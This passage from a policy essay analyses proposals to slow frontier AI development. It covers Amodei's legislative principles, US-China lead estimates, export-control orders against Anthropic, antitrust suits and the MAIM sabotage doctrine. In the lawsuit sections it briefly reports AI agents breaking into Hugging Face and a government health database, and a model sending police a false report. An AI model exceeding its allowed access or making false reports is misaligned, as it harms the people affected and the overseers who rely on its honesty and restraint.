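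This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep the same pace while American ones slowed down. It also assumes that a Chinese lead would be very bad. Amodei gave much the same reasons for this as he had in 2025.

Even on those assumptions, the American lead is too short to give Amodei the extra year or two he hopes for. In a November passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. To gain the time he wants, either the lead has to grow considerably or China has to slow down too.

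Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the shortfall is much larger. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than any lead the United States could plausibly build. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume development only if Beijing insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China. Lifland would therefore restrict China's AI only if negotiation failed, whereas Amodei would do so from the start.

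### The five principles for legislation

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law based on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations must test frontier models.
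3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds one successor after another without human involvement or understanding.
5. The law must pace the frontier itself, for instance by blocking models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The speed limit is the most original of these. Amodei suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. Researchers would have to keep using the previous model. The delay matters more as AI does more of the research, because without it each new model would immediately start speeding up work on its successor.

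Lifland and his colleagues used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the waiting period. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a wide range. Lifland supported the idea but wanted a longer wait, and for the fifth principle he preferred a cap on companies' research compute.

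Amodei's proposals are unusual because they would bind his own company. He also said that a federal law should not override most stricter state laws or protect companies that comply with it from lawsuits. But American companies could train larger models if they did so safely, while Chinese companies could not buy the chips needed, however careful they were.

### What Anthropic has slowed

Anthropic says it has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that pretraining's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic combined would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

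Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also try a version of the waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland uses a model to estimate that the postponement will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both can be right, since a six-week delay can reduce Anthropic's sales and prestige while barely affecting when dangerous AI arrives. The company's other research continues, and so does its competitors' work. The 14-day wait would do more if it lasted, delaying the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar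 work by about four.

Outsiders cannot easily check the postponement because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage. However, Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

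Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It is holding back general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better. Earlier in the year it kept Mythos from general release for about four months, and Amodei said that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. So far, Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks and some releases for longer, but it has not shown that its models are improving more slowly.

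Embedded evaluators could check such claims if they saw the company's training schedules. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, but thezvi says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

### Reactions in the United States and China

In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but did not want the company that was winning to set the pace.

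President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he also said "whoever wins AI wins". He therefore rejected the part of Amodei's plan that would restrain American companies but shared the plan's aim of keeping China behind.

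The Chinese government objected to that aim. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The fears about AI that Chinese officials voiced that week were mostly about the United States. The Korea Times reports that a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

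Later in September, during President Xi's state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* recounts that the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that their presidents affirmed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A hotline could be valuable if agents like OpenAI's broke into Chinese computers, because Washington could explain that it had not ordered an attack. But neither country would have to slow down under this plan.

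### Asking for cooperation while holding China back

Under Amodei's plan, the United States would seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever it does, China gets no relief from them by agreeing to slow down. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of restrictions to give China a reason to sign a mutual agreement.

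Amodei's partial answer is that China does not need a reward for agreeing to measures that protect it anyway, such as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The hotline is some evidence for this, since the two governments announced it while American chip controls were in force. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept a speed limit or a pause, either of which might preserve the American lead.

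Restricting China could also make it more dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. Amodei sees a large lead as a safety margin, but Chinese leaders might see it as a reason to act before it is too late. He could reply that a narrow lead is also dangerous, because neither country would feel able to slow down. Both dangers are plausible, and Amodei's case depends on the danger of a narrow lead being greater.

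Amodei's language may also make talks harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that Amodei would do better to emphasise the dangers both countries face. His language matters less to the plan than the missing incentive, since governments often negotiate with countries they have insulted.

### Spending the lead on speed

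American companies might use a longer lead to move faster instead of making AI safer. Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better.

If nobody says in advance how large a lead is enough, politicians can always postpone the slowdown until the lead is bigger. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks argued for speed by saying that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Qian adds that people often treat other Chinese strengths as signs that China is about to catch up. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this doesn't help much while it lacks the chips to use it.

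Amodei's proposed law would address this worry by requiring companies to take the time. But the restrictions on China are progressing faster than the law. The rule on rented chips is already in force, while the waiting period is an experiment at one company. If Congress never passes the law, Amodei will have helped widen the lead without securing the slowdown that was supposed to justify it. Making tighter controls conditional on limits at home would reduce that risk.

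Parrack, of the research group Forethought, gives a more hopeful reason why companies might slow down. Rushing can cause delays, as when OpenAI had to pause training and cancel a release because of safety problems. A company that avoids such setbacks may lose little by going more steadily. Protecting model weights also takes time, but a lead is worth little if someone can quickly steal the weights. These arguments justify safety work only as far as it benefits the company, so they don't give it a reason to hold back a profitable model that may be dangerous to everyone else.

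### A danger that does not depend on nationality

Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he expects AI to serve the Chinese state. Bauschard sees a contradiction, because if nobody can control very powerful AI, neither Beijing nor Washington could control the models built in its own country.

Amodei's two fears are compatible. He wrote that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided these risks, they could give China military dominance. One can reasonably worry both that the AI will escape control and that the Chinese government will control it, without knowing which will happen.

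The claim that American companies are careful is harder to defend. The incident that changed Amodei's mind happened at an American company, and he acknowledged milder ones at Anthropic. There is some evidence that Chinese developers do less safety testing, as Anthropic argued in May, but a rule aimed at loss of control should then depend on how a developer behaves, wherever it is based. To justify restricting a careful Chinese company, Amodei needs his other argument, about China's government and army.

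### How far behind China would be on its own

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who face less wind because they ride close behind a leader. The Chinese developers distil American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. They can also buy specialised training data for much less than American companies paid a few months earlier. Some ideas reach them through theft or gossip.

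The analysis starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. It then draws on the Institute for Progress, which calculated that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how ability has grown with compute in the past, this should put China about 13 months behind. The Institute estimated that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observed. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

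The estimate of how much distillation contributes rests on little evidence, mainly experiments such as DeepSeek's with its R1 model. ChinaTalk's author also suggests that the true figures may be higher than the headline ones, which leave out two factors. Epoch AI dates models from public release, but American companies often keep their best ones to themselves for months, so the author would add about two months to the lead. The author also thinks that Chinese developers gain more from following than distillation alone explains.

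China seems to depend much less on American work if compute is compared between leading labs rather than between countries. Parrack says that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China overall, but that a leading American lab has only about three and a half times as much as a Chinese counterpart. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, three and a half times is worth about six, which would account for nearly the whole observed gap even if Chinese labs gained nothing from following American ones. Which comparison is right depends on whether progress comes from a country's labs together or from its best one.

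Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and a model that writes software has to show the user its code and many of its actions, which Chinese developers can learn from without seeing the reasoning.

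### What a slowdown would do to the gap

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing American AI. In one, the government limits research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in ability takes several times as much compute. A lab that gives up a large share of its chips therefore loses less ground than one might expect.

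The Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shrink the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, each of which accounts for a little over three months of the gap. If American labs halved their research compute, the gap without following would fall from 13 months to just under ten. The actual lead would then be about three months if following always saves China six and a half months, or about five if it always recovers half the gap. If the labs gave up three-quarters of their compute, the lead would be about three months if following recovers half the gap, and zero if it saves a fixed six and a half months.

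The other kind of slowdown is a delay in releasing models. Companies would keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before selling it. If they held models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. The gap could look smaller to the public, who would compare Chinese models with older American ones.

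Release delays, however, would not address Amodei's main worry. A company could use an unreleased model to build its successor during the delay, and ChinaTalk accepts that delaying releases would not slow the growth of abilities. Amodei's waiting period is aimed at that internal use.

Both forecasts are based on how AI developed when people did most of the research. If American companies had to stop using AI to automate research and Chinese companies did not, China could catch up faster than past trends suggest. Parrack replies that automated research also needs chips, and the United States has far more of them. He estimates that an American lab with three and a half times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could match that lab's pace while spending much of its compute on safety.

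### Whether the plan needs tighter restrictions on China

ChinaTalk's figures weaken the case for widening the lead before slowing down. Amodei assumed in his budget that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. If they depend on American work, they would slow down once they caught up with a stalled American frontier, because they would have no one to follow. The United States could then slow by more than the 6 or 7 months of its visible lead, perhaps by up to 13, before China passed it. ChinaTalk concludes that American regulation might not need an agreement with China.

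The United States would still need its existing controls. The estimate is as high as 13 months partly because of the large gap in compute, which the controls help to maintain. If China could buy as many chips as it wanted, an American slowdown would be much riskier.

The benefit of tighter controls is less clear. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, on top of the quarter or so that is rented, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the United States cut off both, China would lose almost half its compute. But if each halving is worth a little over three months, this would add only about three months to the American lead. For the same reason, an American slowdown would give up fairly little of that lead. Individual companies such as Moonshot could suffer much more because, as Mint notes,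 smaller Chinese labs must keep releasing models to raise money.

On these estimates, ending distillation would add more to the American lead, about six and a half months, and would not take chips away from Chinese hospitals or universities. As long as Chinese developers learn from American models, though, delaying the release of those models also delays Chinese developers' progress. If they had to work independently, they would start further behind, but American companies could no longer slow them down by delaying releases.

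## Limits on developers at home

Amodei's plan would require the American government to restrain American companies, and perhaps those companies to restrain one another. A company that objects to restrictions at home can go to court or lobby for a different law, and the same restrictions can bind its competitors. In practice, companies have not always had these protections.

### The 2023 pause letter

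An early attempt to limit training at home was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, asked every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

The signatories argued that AI was starting to compete with people at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They thought nobody was planning for this carefully enough, and that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions for everyone. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

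The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on sale. The proposal did fairly well on two of the five questions because it applied one rule to every laboratory and specified what the pause was for. But the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4's training run, so outsiders could not have converted "more powerful than GPT-4" into a number of operations. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

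By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, Elon Musk had signed the letter calling for a pause. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced the company on 12 July, when the pause would still have been in effect.

xAI had no model near GPT-4's level, so the pause would not have stopped its work. It would have given xAI six months to catch up while OpenAI held off training a stronger model. Any pause that applies only above the current frontier helps developers who are behind, even if its wording treats everyone alike.

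Musk's AI company is a good reason to discount his signature as evidence. Someone who could not judge the technical claims might have been impressed that a famous businessman wanted to slow a profitable technology, but less so after learning that he was entering the business. But the argument about control never depended on Musk, and many of the other signatories had no AI company to protect. He may also have been sincere. A person can want everyone to stop, expect that they won't, and decide to compete, though he may then be poorly placed to criticize others for doing the same.

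### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the American government used a law written for foreign trade to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which had been on general sale for only a few days, and Mythos 5, a more restricted counterpart. It was the first time the government had forced a company to withdraw a leading model.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Officials use these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used them fairly regularly for chip sales to China. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order therefore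 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers considered two parts of the order new: it treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the Biden administration had controlled only weights, and it treated using a model remotely as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software remotely was not an export.

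The order restricted access to finished models. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality. The order did not limit training, so Anthropic could have started a larger training run the next day. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that keeping foreign employees away from a model might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it, but Lutnick exempted those employees from the controls on Mythos two weeks later.

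A limit on release comes too late for someone worried about loss of control. OpenAI was still testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face that summer, and one was an unreleased prototype, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. An order like the one against Anthropic would not have prevented the attack.

### What officials explained and what they kept private

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a risk of the company's models being diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters, which saw a copy (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). Both reports can be correct if he named the legal ground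 without giving facts to support it.

The dispute was over a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, called the result a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a much milder account. The company said that the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

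If Anthropic was right, switching off Fable did little to stop attackers, who could use a competitor's model. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders took Anthropic's side in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. But outsiders cannot determine whether Anthropic was right, because the government published neither its evidence nor its order. It also did not explain why it left alone other companies whose models had similar abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

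Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos remained available only to approved American organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but, as Spencer Fane points out, set no criteria for doing so.

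### Whether this amounts to licensing

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a separate executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for new frontier models. The National Security Agency would decide which models were good enough at hacking to qualify. Their developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump's order stated that this part did not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

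On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would limit GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release generally, to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that they still had not released the framework.

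Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that these steps together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order, because the government had just switched off a competitor's best product. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion.

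A licensing system normally requires a company to ask permission, lets officials refuse, and penalises those who go ahead anyway. The letter to Anthropic explicitly contained all three features for foreign access. OpenAI had no such legal duty, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. "De facto licensing" is still a fair description, at least for the two companies' most powerful models.

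An informal system is also harder to challenge, because when a company agrees to a request, a judge has no order to strike down. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit system that Congress had not authorised.

Few people in this dispute object to the government having some power to block a dangerous model. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for such a power, with decisions based on outside assessments and safeguards against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power with disclosure and judicial review. It warns that, under a secret system, officials could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that they have done so, but the public would have no reliable way to find out.

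### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

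The accord set no limit on compute, training or the speed of progress. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the signing but did not sign. In early December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month.

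Such auditors may achieve little, for reasons Karpf gave twelve days before the signing, when he wrote about Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. He argued that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He saw evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and may hope for a much better paid job there, as being in a weaker position. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. Audits could still reveal problems that a company has missed. But if the companies adopt the measures and keep racing, the accord will make the race somewhat safer without slowing it.

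### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Competitors can also restrict one another by agreement. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the standard example is a cartel whose members agree to produce less in order to charge more. Customers of AI companies pay partly for improvement, so an agreement to improve more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to produce less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled and accepted a ban on such agreements.

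A safety motive doesn't necessarily make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a society of engineers' ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI would face much the same objection if they agreed to limit how fast they develop AI on the grounds that going faster is unsafe.

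On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The four hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They pointed to the other companies' leaders publicly agreeing with Amodei on the day he published. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global slowdown. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to the companies doing so together.

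The case looks difficult to win. Courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and competitors may make similar public statements without one. The subscribers must also show that they received less than they would have otherwise, but Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. It later decided to postpone a training run, apparently on its own.

Their underlying worry is more reasonable. Leading companies could use a joint slowdown to save money and discourage newcomers while claiming to protect the public. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic.

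Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is probably right about measures a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, but companies probably would need an exemption or a new law before agreeing to limit their speed. Even a Justice Department promise not to sue would not fully solve the problem, because private customers can also bring antitrust cases.

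In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered its question about a formal antitrust exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help with much of what the companies want to discuss, since warning each other about a security flaw or comparing test methods seldom harms customers. It would help less with an agreement to slow development. The safest legal route to a joint slowdown is a statute that imposes it on everyone, and competitors may lawfully lobby together for such a statute.

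### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing the most advanced models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs relied on a statute that allows suits over unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they listed five such practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence. No defendant had responded by 13 November.

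The plaintiffs say these practices create a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. They must also show that they have lost money or property themselves, and they argue that the danger forced them to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from an association of doctors in 2023, which gives this part of the case some support.

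The plaintiffs also quote the defendants' leaders. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that Amodei put the chance of AI going very badly at one in four, and that Musk warned in 2023 of "civilization destruction". Three years before the lawsuit, Musk signed a letter asking for a moratorium on other companies' largest models, and the plaintiffs want a judge to impose something similar on his.

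These warnings make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy. But Amodei's figure of one in four was a guess about the whole future of AI, so it is weak evidence about whether the next version of Claude would hurt anyone. The incidents listed in the complaint are better evidence. For example, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health database, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report. Even so, a judge might think stricter containment should come before a halt.

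A victory could also leave the public knowing less about the danger, because if courts treat an executive's warnings as admissions, company lawyers will tell executives to stop giving them. The companies can object that an order would bind five American developers and leave Moonshot free to continue.

A narrower case may already have had more effect. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in November. It is unclear how much the suit contributed to the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with its agents' misconduct.

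Plaintiffs have therefore sued some of the same companies both for agreeing to slow down and for refusing to stop. The claims are legally compatible because obeying a court order is not a conspiracy. A judge could forbid the companies to agree privately to slow down and still order each of them to stop.

### Safeguards at home and between states

An American developer can normally challenge the government in court, learn of a new rule before it takes effect, and expect its competitors to face the same rule. Anthropic had few of these protections under the June order because Commerce used its powers over exports. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies, including its requirement of public notice. Mayer Brown reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued anyway, arguing among other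 things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. But an order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

Foreign companies sometimes got more warning than Anthropic. China announced its rules on foreign products containing its rare earths more than seven weeks before they were due to start. The American rule on rented chips gave existing data centres 90 days. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes, according to the Atlantic Council. The order also applied only to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Without published criteria, nobody can rule out that officials singled it out because of that dispute.

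Still, Anthropic could negotiate with officials in Washington within days, and its executives can lobby Congress for a better law. Foreign users had fewer options. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned Trump that the ability to turn off American AI overnight was harmful. A French hospital that lost Fable would have had to rely on Macron to persuade the US government.

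Of the safeguards missing between states, an equal rule that someone can enforce matters most for a slowdown. OpenAI may accept a delay more readily if Google has to accept it too. Congress can guarantee that with a statute, inspectors and fines, but it can't guarantee that a laboratory in Beijing will also delay.

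## Threats to sabotage a rival's training run

No court can make an American laboratory and a Chinese one obey the same limit. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that states could limit each other by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it.

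A state that imposes export controls withholds something. Under MAIM it would damage something its rival already has, which is much harder to justify.

### Why a state would threaten sabotage

The argument for MAIM is about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even defeat their nuclear deterrents. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use such power peacefully.

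They think the most likely route there is an "intelligence recursion", their term for the full recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit. It could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or leave the developer unable to control the result, which would endanger everyone. A rival therefore has reason to fear for its survival whether or not the developer keeps control, so it prepares to disable the project. If the developer expects this, it has less reason to start the project.

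The threats escalate in steps. States begin by spying on each other's projects, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Escalating slowly gives the other side a chance to back down.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats threats of sabotage as already partly under way and proposes ways to make the standoff more stable. Governments would discuss what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and gradually replace spying with agreed inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must be able to see the other's projects and sabotage them.

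Governments would therefore have to leave their most valuable AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But spies close enough to disrupt a project may also be able to steal from it. Anthropic postponed a training run partly to protect its model's weights from theft, but under MAIM a rival might see very strong protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

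### A forecast and a recommendation

Two claims run together in the debate: that states will behave this way, and that they should. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates them and breaks the forecast into three premises, with China as the attacker:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
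3. If China does that, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will restrain American AI development. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a forecast can be fairly unlikely even if each step is more likely than not.

Evidence for the forecast must come from governments' beliefs and capabilities. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) says that neither government seemed to expect a sudden moment of defeat, and that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but considers a state more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. If so,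 the leading state may be more likely to attack than the one behind it.

The Center for AI Safety urges policymakers to "put this strategy into action", but a strategy isn't wise just because states are likely to follow it. Justifying the recommendation requires comparing it with the alternatives. Delaney points out that the choice also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one values a future shared with China.

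Hendrycks and Khoja often defend the recommendation by appealing to the forecast. When critics say MAIM could start a war, they reply that the race to superintelligence creates that danger anyway, and that MAIM would channel it. This defense works only if states would be close to attacking each other without the doctrine. If Mazarr is right that they are not, a government that announced the doctrine would create some of the danger of war itself.

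The threat is mutual, so whatever justifies American sabotage of a Chinese project would justify Chinese sabotage of an American one. An American official who endorsed MAIM would have to accept that China could rightly disable a data centre in Texas. China would probably have reason to act first, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and are likely to be closer to an intelligence recursion. Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason to attack, since it can't compete in AI. The mutual threat counts in MAIM's favour in one respect, because its proponents accept the same rule for both sides, which American supporters of chip controls generally do not.

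### Where the line is and who could see it

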